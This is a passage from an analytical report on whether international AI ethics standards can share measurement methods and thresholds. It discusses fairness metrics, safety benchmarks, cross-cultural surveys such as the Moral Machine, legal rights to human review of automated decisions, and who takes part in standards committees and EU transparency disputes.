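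A second laboratory would repeat the mistake, because it would use the same ratings. Agreement between laboratories shows that a measure is reliable, and standards bodies are good at achieving reliability. To assess validity, Jacobs and Wallach suggest asking, among other things, whether the measure covers every relevant part of the construct, whether it agrees with other accepted measures, and what happens to people once organisations start using it. Someone who knows the jobs and the managers may be able to answer these questions better than a testing laboratory.

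Jacobs and Wallach also argue that disputes about fairness measures are often really disputes about what fairness is. An employer who wants equal precision and a campaigner who wants equal selection rates may both measure correctly, but they are measuring different things. More precise formulas won't resolve their disagreement, though they might make it easier to see, which is a modest benefit of standardising each formula separately.

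Transparency raises the same issue in a milder form. IEEE 7001 reliably measures whether a system has certain features. Those features amount to transparency only if they help people understand the system better, and the doubts of Schor and colleagues' interviewees suggest that they may not.

### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

The screening vendor might build its product on a general-purpose language model. Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is in effect a method of measurement, so a popular one could be proposed as an international standard.

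AILuminate is among the most ambitious AI safety benchmarks. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released the first full version in December 2024. It has 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, defamation and advice on suicide. MLCommons keeps half the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. It uses a set of other AI models to check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's guidelines.

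AILuminate also sets thresholds, most of them relative to a reference system made up of openly available models. If the reference gives unacceptable answers to 2% of the prompts, a model with a rate between 1% and 3% is "Good" and one below 1% is "Very Good". "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%. The limits for the other grades depend on how other models perform, not on how much harm is tolerable. SC 42 similarly suggests that an automated system should do no worse than humans.

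The grade also depends on what the benchmark leaves out. A model that refused every request would give no unacceptable answers, so it would be rated "Excellent", although nobody could use it. An employer could not infer shortlisting rates from the grade, because a model can avoid hateful language and still rank women lower.

Language affects the results too. In an exercise led by Singapore, members of an international network of government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and French. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI models that judged the answers, which the testers checked against human reviewers. A difference between two countries' scores may therefore come from the tested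 model, the translation or the judge.

Translating a bias benchmark isn't enough, because stereotypes differ between countries. *KoBBQ* (2024) adapts an American benchmark for South Korea. Jin and colleagues kept some questions, changed the groups named in others, removed those that didn't fit, and added categories for stereotypes about educational background and region of origin within Korea. The Korean and American versions share a method, but their scores aren't directly comparable.

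Some researchers try to avoid scoring a model on its moral conclusions. *MoReBench* (2025) presents models with 1,000 moral dilemmas and assesses their reasoning against more than 23,000 criteria written by experts, such as whether a model identifies who could be harmed. This resembles a process standard, since two models can reach opposite conclusions and both score well. But experts still had to decide which considerations a good answer should mention and how much weight to give each one.

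Many benchmarks also have weak construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that benchmarks are often presented as measures of vaguely defined or disputed concepts, such as safety, and that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A committee that adopted such a benchmark unchanged would give official status to a score whose meaning is unclear.

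SC 42 seems to be working more on how to test AI systems than on a particular set of questions. By 2025 its 42119 series on testing included work on a part about assessing the quality of generative systems that answer text prompts with text (ISO/IEC 42119-8). MLCommons owns the AILuminate benchmark and can change its prompts whenever models or hazards change, which would be hard to do through an ISO/IEC process that can take three years. A standard for how to build, run and report a benchmark would last longer than one that fixed the prompts, and countries could apply it to different questions.

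### Where a common method or threshold is realistic

On the evidence so far, the prospects for a common method and a common threshold differ considerably from one property to another.

| Property | Common method of measurement | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, notices and other transparency features | Realistic, since testers check whether the feature is there | Realistic as a minimum for a given kind of use |
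| Understandable and truthful explanations | Partly, with tests on real users in each language | Unlikely, because needs differ |
| Fairness between groups | Realistic for each formula separately, but not for fairness as a whole | Unlikely worldwide, though a country can set one for a given use |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Realistic for an agreed list of hazards, checked in each language | Realistic only where laws already agree |
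| Human oversight | Partly, for example by planting errors and counting how many the recruiter catches | Depends on the harm an uncaught error would cause |
| Overall ethical quality | Possible only with agreed weights | Unlikely |

Transparency features are the best candidates for an international standard because testers can see whether they are present and because, like the contrast ratio in the web accessibility guidelines, they usually help some people without harming others. A worldwide minimum standard is also plausible for a few hazards, such as sexual images of children, which nearly every country bans. It is much less plausible for defamation or hate speech, where an answer that is lawful in one country may be a crime in another.

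For fairness, the most useful common method would be a list of measures that every laboratory calculates the same way and reports together. Each country could then apply its own limit to whichever measure its law treats as decisive. A single certificate would require countries to agree first on which measure is decisive, because a product often can't satisfy two of the measures at once.

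## How far ethical judgements about AI differ between regions and cultures

Surveys find that judgements about fairness differ between countries, but also that people within each country disagree a great deal and that changing the form of a question can change the answers dramatically. The differences between countries therefore do not by themselves show that Brazil, Germany and India are too different culturally to agree on a decisive measure of fairness.

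### Words, priorities and violations

People may disagree about how to define an ethical property, how much it matters compared with others, or what counts as violating it. Each kind of disagreement causes problems at a different level of a standard.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives an example of people using the same word differently. Participants in the Global AI Dialogues project broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerian participants took this to mean high-quality output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. A committee that noticed the difference could define two terms. The danger is that a committee's members all vote for "accessible" without noticing that they mean different things by it.

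Differences in priority are harder to resolve. To test for caste bias, the screening vendor has to learn its applicants' castes, which intrudes on their privacy. People who define fairness and privacy identically may still disagree about whether to accept that intrusion, depending on which they value more. They could not agree on an overall ethics score, because it requires deciding how much weight each property gets, and they would struggle to agree on a threshold wherever improving one property worsens another. They could still use the same formula to measure the shortlisting gap.

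Finally, two people who both put fairness first may disagree about whether a gap of 0.06 is discrimination, or whether an employer may prefer younger applicants. When people disagree about what counts as a violation, they cannot agree on a common threshold, and sometimes they cannot agree on which groups to compare either. Procedures are the least affected by all these differences. For example, the vendor can follow a rule to record its decision about caste data, whatever it decides.

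### The Moral Machine

The largest study of how moral judgements about machines vary around the world is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that began in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions collected in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

Players saw a car that couldn't stop in time and decided who should die, for example three elderly pedestrians or the three passengers. Each session had 13 such dilemmas. A program generated them by varying nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each factor, the team calculated the difference between the two kinds of character in their probability of being saved. For age the difference was 0.49, which means that players choosing between a young and an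 old character saved the young one about 75% of the time. The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The team then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their preferences, and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for saving the young was much weaker here.
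- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Players here had a stronger preference for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

Players in all three clusters favoured people who were crossing legally, and to about the same extent.

The clusters can make countries look more different than they are. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled each preference by how much it varied between countries, so a preference that barely varied counted as much as one that varied widely. The method also produces groups even when there are no sharp boundaries between them. The clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences, not the direction.

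### Objections to the Moral Machine

The players weren't a representative sample, since they had chosen to visit the website. Awad and colleagues concede this but point out that their results fit what researchers already knew about cultural differences. For example, countries culturally closer to the United States also had moral preferences more similar to those of the United States (a correlation of 0.49). This is a fair defence of the overall pattern, but a weaker defence of the exact strength of a preference in any one country, where the players may have been mostly young and interested in technology.

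The dilemmas are also artificial. Players knew exactly who everyone was and who would die, which no real car could know. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that using trolley problems to validate a machine's decisions misunderstands what such thought experiments are for. The team answers that it had to simplify to keep the study manageable, and that cars will have to distribute smaller risks between road users anyway.

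The most damaging objection is that players of the game could save the woman or the man but couldn't say that the car should ignore sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simplified versions of the dilemmas to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women and about 80% for children and elderly people.

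The Moral Machine team answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. When Bigman and Gray used less flattering wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had stated their preferences on sliders, with equal treatment at the midpoint. On these, players still favoured the young, but their most common answer on sex, fitness and social status was equality. In the case of status this contradicted their own choices in the game. (Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced where some players left it.)

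Both sides' data suggest that most people don't want cars to take account of sex or status, but the two sides still disagree about age. Adding one option to a survey could reverse a result, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a standard on public opinion. However, Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries, so their study can't show whether people in the Eastern and Southern clusters would also choose equality.

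Even a perfect survey would measure what people prefer, which may not be right. In the Moral Machine experiment, players in countries with greater income inequality were more inclined to save high-status characters over low-status ones (a correlation of 0.41). A standard that followed local preferences would make self-driving cars in those countries favour high-status people more strongly. Awad and colleagues don't propose such a standard. They say public preferences need not decide policy, but policymakers should know them so that they can explain unpopular rules.

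In 2017, a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving decided that in an unavoidable accident a car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It said programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. The ban on using age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, but the commission based it on the equal worth of every individual and so didn't need a survey to justify it.

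The commission also thought that genuine dilemmas could not be clearly standardised, because too much depends on the situation. But it called for international standards for the procedures by which a car hands control back to its driver and logs the handover.

### Differences within countries and between them

The studies of everyday AI suggest that opinions vary widely within each country, so national standards are not the obvious solution they would be if, for example, Germans mostly agreed with one another and disagreed with Indians.

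Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Participants chose between chatbot answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, and in whether they emphasised security or self-expression. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, and substantial minorities leaned towards each combination of values. The 21 language models tested varied much less than the people. Their English answers were almost all secular and in favour of self-expression, which matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

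*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, rated the answers they got from 21 language models. Region seemed to matter, since one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance. Americans also disagreed among themselves, choosing their most popular model at most 45% of the time when it competed with three others.

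PRISM participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided over whether it should reflect their own values (an average of 54, with a standard deviation of 26). All participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, so the study probably understates how much people differ worldwide.

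Respondents also described in their own words how AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% asked for truthfulness and that no other value reached 25%. But some of those who asked for truthfulness wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular facts. They would all welcome a standard that required AI to be "truthful", but they would disagree about whether a particular system met it. Only 12% of the answers mentioned fairness and equality. The answers were also difficult to classify. When two people independently coded a sample of them, their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

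*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of nationality with individual differences. The researchers asked 829 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems. Each system had four of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in published guidelines. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight people gave each principle.

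The weight for privacy was 0.37 in Australia, 0.23 in Germany and 0.08 in China. Under the researchers' formula, adding a promise of privacy to one of two equally attractive systems raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 59% in Australia, 56% in Germany and 52% in China. This difference in priority is modest, and it may be partly an artefact, because the Chinese sample came from a different online panel and had low weights for most of the principles. Its members may have cared less about the principles or chosen less consistently.

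Carroll and colleagues then compared several statistical models of the choices. A model that took account of country and type of use fitted the data better than one that ignored both, but it needed 55 more coefficients and did worse on the BIC, a standard criterion that penalises complexity. A model that ignored nationality and sorted people into four groups by their choices did best on every criterion. The largest group, with 47% of participants, seemed indifferent to every principle except that developers should take responsibility. Nationality did matter, since Chinese participants were about 16 percentage points more likely than average to belong to this group, but all four groups included people from more than one country.

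The type of use affected the weight given to fairness more than the country did. The weight was 0.19 higher when the system assessed bank loans than when it taught students, while the largest difference between two countries was 0.13. Recruitment wasn't among the uses tested, but it resembles lending more than teaching because an institution decides who gets something scarce. Countries might therefore agree more easily on a fairness standard for hiring than on one for all AI systems.

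Support for fairness varies between surveys. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about what AI systems should do, with a focus on content moderation. Accuracy and safety had the strongest support in both countries, while support for fairness was more cautious, especially in Germany. Yet the Germans in Carroll and colleagues' experiment gave fairness almost as much weight as privacy, their top priority. One likely reason is that the experiment described fairness as preventing discrimination and letting people appeal, which few people would oppose.

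The largest of the new surveys also had the broadest question, which was whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, and sorted the respondents into eleven profiles based on their other values and circumstances. Favourable views ranged from 49.1% in the least positive profile to 62.2% in the most positive, and most of the variation was within profiles. This shows that broad values are a poor guide to what a person thinks of AI. The result doesn't show how much nationality matters, because the profiles aren't countries.

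Flanders and Nungsari also found that people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Belief in science was the best predictor of a favourable view overall, but the most favourable group of countries was religious and traditional, and not especially optimistic about science. However, the question is far too general for a standards committee to learn from the answers what people would accept in a hiring system.

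### Whether experts differ less than the public

Experts from different countries probably differ less than their publics do, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) summarises a 2025 Pew survey that compared more than 5,000 members of the American public with more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. The experts were significantly more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medical care, education and the economy. All the experts lived in the United States, so the survey does not show what experts elsewhere think.

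Delphi studies could help to show how far ethical judgements about AI differ between countries, but they rarely report votes by country. Even the near-unanimity of the FUTURE-AI consortium, with members from 50 countries, is weak evidence of international agreement, because the members had all chosen to join the project.

If experts do agree more than the public does, a standard would be easier to write but not necessarily easier for the public to accept. An expert from Delhi and one from Berlin could quickly agree on a numerical limit that neither public wants.

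### The right to a human decision in official texts

Official texts are better evidence of what a company has to do than surveys are. Human oversight is a useful property to compare, because several countries give people rights against decisions made by computers alone. The table covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, and Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 as amended in 2019.

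| | EU, Article 22 | China, Article 24 | Brazil, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Automated ones with a major influence on a person's rights and interests | Solely automated ones that affect a person's interests, including their professional profile |
| What the person can demand | Not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws | An explanation, and no decision by automated means alone | A review of the decision |
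| Whether a human must take part | Yes, on request, where the exception is a contract or consent | The right to refuse implies it | No |
| What the company must disclose | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" (under other articles) | How the decision came about | The criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets |

All three laws let a rejected applicant challenge a decision that no human made. But if the vendor responded to every complaint by running the application through a second model, that could count as a review in Brazil. It would not satisfy a German applicant who is entitled to human intervention, and a Chinese applicant could refuse to accept a decision made this way.

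Brazil's Congress voted for human review, but the president vetoed the clause in 2019 on the grounds that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of start-ups. The disagreement was between two branches of one government and was mostly about cost, so it does not show that Brazilian culture places less value on human judgement.

Similar wording doesn't always mean that countries reached the same view independently. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 follows, almost word for word, the EU article that gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by computer. It adds that the company must tell people in writing when it has made such a decision. India's data protection act of 2023 has no comparable right.

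A common procedure is still possible. The vendor could arrange for a trained person to reconsider any rejection on request, with the power to overturn it, and could give the applicant the main reasons. This would go a long way towards meeting all these laws and would exceed what India's act requires. However, the laws contain no agreed threshold for how much human involvement is enough. A recruiter who approves a list of 540 names in ten minutes has in some sense taken part in the decision, and none of the laws sets a minimum time per application or a minimum share of rankings that a recruiter should change.

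### From disagreement to a common standard

Ethical disagreement between cultures makes a common standard impossible only if they disagree about what the standard would specify. People who dispute whether a value of 0.06 is too large, for example, must already agree on how to calculate it.

Disagreement does not make standards impossible. Countries set minimum wages even though opinion also varies widely within them, as it does in Brazil and India. They can do this because they have elections, parliaments and courts, whose decisions people mostly accept even when they lose. No equivalent institutions exist worldwide to regulate hiring software. The lack of anyone with the authority to set a global limit on the shortlisting gap may therefore be a bigger obstacle than cultural differences.

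This conclusion depends on surveys that didn't ask about hiring or caste. On some questions, countries may differ much more than has been found so far, and a well-designed standard would allow for this.

Structural engineers already have international standards that allow for national differences. The Eurocodes, European standards for designing buildings and bridges, prescribe common methods of calculation but leave certain values for each country to set in a national annex. Some of these values depend on natural conditions, such as the weight of snow on a roof. Others, such as safety factors, reflect how much safety a country is prepared to pay for. An engineer from Portugal can therefore work in Finland by using a familiar method with Finnish values.

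A standard for hiring software could work the same way. The main text would define the formulas, the minimum sample sizes and the format of the report. Each annex would state which groups to compare, which measure is decisive and what limit applies, so the vendor would use one test method with three sets of settings. India's annex could add caste, and Brazil's could add colour and marital status, which the country's constitution forbids as hiring criteria, along with sex and age.

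A country could use its annex to protect its employers, or leave out a group that most of its citizens look down on. The standard could guard against this with a minimum list of protected grounds that no annex may shorten. The International Labour Organization's Convention 111 of 1958 already provides a suitable list for employment discrimination: race, colour, sex, religion, political opinion, national extraction and social origin. Brazil, China, Germany and India have ratified it, but the United States has not. The ILO's supervisory experts treat caste as a form of social origin, so India's annex would have to include caste.

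Applying even this list would take some judgement. Testing for bias by political opinion would mean asking applicants how they vote, and many would reasonably refuse to answer. The convention also contains no figures, so it could settle which groups to compare but not how large a gap to allow.

Tests of language models could use locally adapted questions, as the Korean adaptation of an American bias benchmark does. An international standard could specify whom to consult about such adaptations and how to check the translation.

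Each of these designs moves the hardest choices to a national body, which may be no more representative than the international one. If software exporters dominated the committee that wrote India's annex, they would probably set a limit on caste bias that suited them.

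## Who takes part in AI standard-setting and who adopts the results

Real standards committees publish so little about their members that outsiders would struggle to spot one like the invented committee of software exporters writing India's annex. ISO and IEC count votes by country, and a country's vote doesn't show whose interests it represents. Even the European Commission has no official figures on how many of JTC 21's experts work for industry.

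### Which countries vote and which lead

Of the more than 170 national standards bodies in ISO, about forty are participating members of SC 42 and roughly two dozen more are observers. Most countries, including most in Africa and Latin America, therefore get no vote until the enquiry stage, when others have already written the text. A new project needs experts from only five participating members, so a few countries can draft a standard that dozens of others later adopt.

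The American standards body, ANSI, has run SC 42's secretariat from the start. The convenors of the first five working groups came from Canada, China, Ireland, Japan and the United States.

China's role has grown, though the published numbers are hard to interpret. A November headline in 南方都市报, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), puts the number of international AI standards led by China at 78, in fields that include data governance and human–computer interaction. Another Chinese report from the same year gave 29, but counted only "foundational and common" standards. SC 42 had 92 standards published or in development in July, so China would be leading 85% of its work if all 78 belonged there. That is very unlikely, and the figure probably also covers projects at ITU and in other ISO and IEC committees.

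Leading a project gives a country's experts influence over the agenda and the first draft, even though project leaders are supposed to set national positions aside. But these totals count a standard on data formats the same as one on fairness. The 78 projects show that China invests heavily in standards, but they are weak evidence of whose ethical views the texts contain.

### Who the European experts work for

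In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, reported that it had classified 55% of 143 JTC 21 members as representatives of companies or consultancies. The group had to work out affiliations itself because CEN and CENELEC don't publish them.

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire two months later. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. If both counts covered the same people and used the same categories, they would add up to more than 100%.

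The most likely explanation is how the "independents" were classified. A self-employed consultant who advises software companies might choose that category, while Corporate Europe Observatory would count the same person under consultancies. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more willing to answer the questionnaire. Outsiders can't check either explanation, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. Even with a login, the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

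Official reports don't fully show who takes part in standard-setting. EU law requires CEN to report every year on stakeholder participation, but much of the data in its 2025 report came from an online survey of its own members, the national standards bodies.

The Commission argues that a strong industry presence is justified because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This is reasonable for a clause on log formats, but less convincing for one on which biases count as unwanted, since the applicants affected by that choice will never use the standard.

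### What a seat costs

Standards bodies don't pay the experts who write their texts. If someone spends one day a week on a three-year project, their employer loses about 150 working days. A software company can accept that loss in return for early knowledge of its future obligations and some influence over them, but a group that advises rejected job applicants has no product sales to cover the cost.

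Travel adds to the cost of taking part. The meeting on EN 18286's remaining comments took five days in London, and work on the bias and data drafts took three days in Delft. Online meetings help, but someone in São Paulo or Delhi may have to join in the middle of the night. The drafting is in English, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. In a standard, "shall" creates a requirement, while "should" only makes a recommendation.

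Newcomers also have trouble following the work, because finished standards usually cost money and unfinished ones are confidential. Even readers of the newsletter that ETUC helps to produce have to ask their national standards body for details of a draft. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the European Ombudsman.

The EU partly funds four organisations that represent interests standards bodies tend to miss. The grants below are annual averages reported by the Commission and cover all standards work, from toys to AI.

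| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

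Funding isn't the only factor in how much these organisations work on AI. ETUC receives less than half as much funding as ECOS but does far more work on AI, presumably because AI is more urgent for trade unions than for environmental groups. The Commission's evaluation of the system, published in June 2025, found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs and that their technical participation has grown. It also found that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process, the way standards bodies are run, and a lack of people who know how standards work.

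### The two court rulings behind the Ombudsman's inquiry

Whether the public has a right to know who writes a standard depends partly on whether the standard is law. The Court of Justice first dealt with whether a standard is law in a case from Ireland. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone, and the floor cracked. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The company sued the supplier, and the Irish courts, which had to consider a European standard for the stone, asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body.

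The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016 that it could rule on the standard, which formed part of EU law because the Commission had requested it and published a reference to it, and because following it had legal effects. Until then, people had regarded such standards as self-regulation that courts could not review, according to *When the technical meets the political* (johansen.se). The judges also cited the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies, which critics could then hold the Commission to.

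Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, argued that if harmonised standards are law, people should be able to read them for free. They asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused and won in the EU's General Court in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024.

The second ruling concerned finished standards whose references the Commission had already published. The Court did not decide whether people may also see the minutes of the meetings where experts wrote the standards, or a list of who attended.

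### From the complaint to the outcome

In its complaint of 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend the rulings to the drafting process. It argued that the Commission was failing to apply the rule of law to the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

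The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the two bodies produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law and sent thirteen questions.

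In its reply to Corporate Europe Observatory that January, the European Commission (2025) had already accepted that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It said it had responded by asking CEN and CENELEC to run an inclusive process and gather expertise in fundamental rights.

In its February 2026 answer to the Ombudsman, the European Commission now accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but it described standardisation itself as "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They could explain the law and warn of problems, but they did not write the text or vote.

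The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 ruling therefore doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn part of their income by selling standards. It also said it had no record of the experts' affiliations.

The Commission relied most on its own review of the finished standards. Its checklist requires a standard to leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and to contain reproducible tests. In February 2025, a dozen officials had tested the checklist on all the drafts and found, among other problems, requirements at the wrong level of detail. The checklist guards against sloppy or unlawful texts. But the requirement to leave no room for arbitrary choices also pushes experts to settle questions that a draft might otherwise leave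 open, such as how much bias is acceptable, so it becomes more important to know who those experts are.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was satisfied about monitoring but not about transparency. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

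The European Ombudsman's decision followed on 25 November 2026. Its summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that Anjinho found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work meaningfully, and was trying to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported the decision two days later.

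The Ombudsman examined how the Commission behaved, so the finding doesn't show that JTC 21 has a fair balance of members, and the suggestions aren't binding. The Commission's argument about legal effect now applies less widely, because EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal in October. On the Court's reasoning, that standard is now part of EU law and the public can ask to see it, but people still have no settled right to learn who argued for which clause.

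### What outsiders have changed in a text

Secrecy also makes it hard to find out whether consumer groups and unions achieve anything by taking part. CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC with arguing for stronger consumer protection in EN 18286 but names no clause that changed as a result. The code of conduct forbids experts to reveal who said what outside the official minutes, which aren't public.

Older standards provide better evidence. The international safety standard for household appliances was long written for able-bodied adults. Manuals for kettles and irons carried a warning that the product was not intended for use without supervision by children or by people with reduced physical, sensory or mental capabilities. ANEC campaigned against this for years, and the European edition eventually included disabled people and children aged eight and over among the users whose safety the design must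 consider. That was a value judgement about whom a product is for, much like deciding whether a job applicant counts as a "user" of screening software.

Labour had a similar effect on ISO 26000. Trade unions were one of six stakeholder groups in the drafting, and ISO had agreed with the International Labour Organization (ILO) that the text would be consistent with the ILO's conventions. Labour practices became one of the standard's core subjects. SC 42 later used ISO 26000 as a source for its 2022 report on ethical and societal concerns about AI, which also has sections on labour practices. The unions' work in the 2000s therefore influenced the AI report, although the report imposes no obligations.

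AI guidelines written without that history tend to leave out labour law. An ILO working paper from October 2026 cites a review of 245 AI ethics guidelines, of which more than 60% discuss work but fewer than 20% mention the ILO or its standards (Human Resources Director, *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds*, 2026). Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan, who wrote the paper, work for the ILO, so they have an interest in its standards getting more attention.

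Agustí-Panareda and Samaan also found that AI ethics and labour standards largely agree on justice, doing good and avoiding harm, but that AI ethics has no clear equivalent to the right to collective bargaining. A guideline may recommend that the screening vendor explain a rejection to the person concerned, but it is unlikely to recommend that an employer negotiate with a union before buying the software. Experts could agree completely on the principles in those 245 documents and still overlook collective bargaining, the protection that many workers rely on most.

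### Why India adopted an SC 42 report word for word

The Bureau of Indian Standards published SC 42's report on ethical and societal concerns as an Indian Standard in May 2023. In the national foreword, the Bureau declares the text suitable "without deviations" and notes only two conventions: readers should take "International Standard" to mean "Indian Standard", and India writes decimals with a point instead of a comma.

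One interpretation is that India agrees with the report. India is a voting member of SC 42, and its own AI committee recommended the adoption. The text isn't meant to promote any set of values, so India had little to reject. Publishing an international text unchanged is also normal. Australia and Slovenia have done so with ISO/IEC 42001, and few people would take that as a sign of weakness.

The other interpretation is that India depends on texts written mainly elsewhere. Adopting a report takes much less work than writing one, and trade rules favour countries that follow international standards. The report's list of grounds for discrimination doesn't name caste, which an Indian committee writing its own list would surely have included. India voted against ISO 26000 in 2010, as did the United States, yet the report it adopted in 2023 treats ISO 26000 as one of its fundamental sources. India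 may have changed its mind, or the AI committee may not have known or cared how another committee had voted.

An identical text fits both interpretations, so the record of comments would be the most useful evidence for deciding between them. If India proposed adding caste and later accepted "social origin" as good enough, it compromised. If India never raised the matter, the adoption shows little more than that nobody objected.

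Whether a country ever modifies or rejects standards would also help show if it is making a choice when it adopts others unchanged. ISO and IEC allow a national body to publish a "modified" version, provided that it lists and explains its changes. Europe, for example, was willing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary standard but not as a way to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, there were "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. India adopted the same standard unchanged, but it had no AI law that could conflict with ISO's definition.

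India has its own TEC standard for fairness testing, the area where it probably had most to lose by copying. ITU is drafting a recommendation that includes the standard's score, so India contributes ideas as well as adopting them. Its copying therefore looks more like a way to save effort for other work than a sign of dependence. The same copying would be much better evidence of dependence in a country that sends no experts to SC 42 and writes no AI standards of its own.

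A technical report can remain in a national catalogue for years without a regulator, court or buyer citing it. Adoption would therefore be stronger evidence of agreement if Indian employers began to put the text into their contracts.

### What the American and Chinese governments want

Both governments want to shape international AI standards. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told its AI standards centre to help ensure American "dominance" of them. The following month, in its AI Action Plan, the White House complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the agency's members adopted the Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 but is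 due to leave again at the end of 2026.

American companies can still work in SC 42, where ANSI, a private organisation, represents the country. Conflict is likely over particular properties. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the idea that a gap in outcomes can be evidence of discrimination even if nobody intended it. The four-fifths rule for hiring rests on that idea, as would a limit of 0.05 on the gap in shortlisting rates. American delegates might accept a formula for measuring the gap, but the government's present policy gives them little reason to support a limit.

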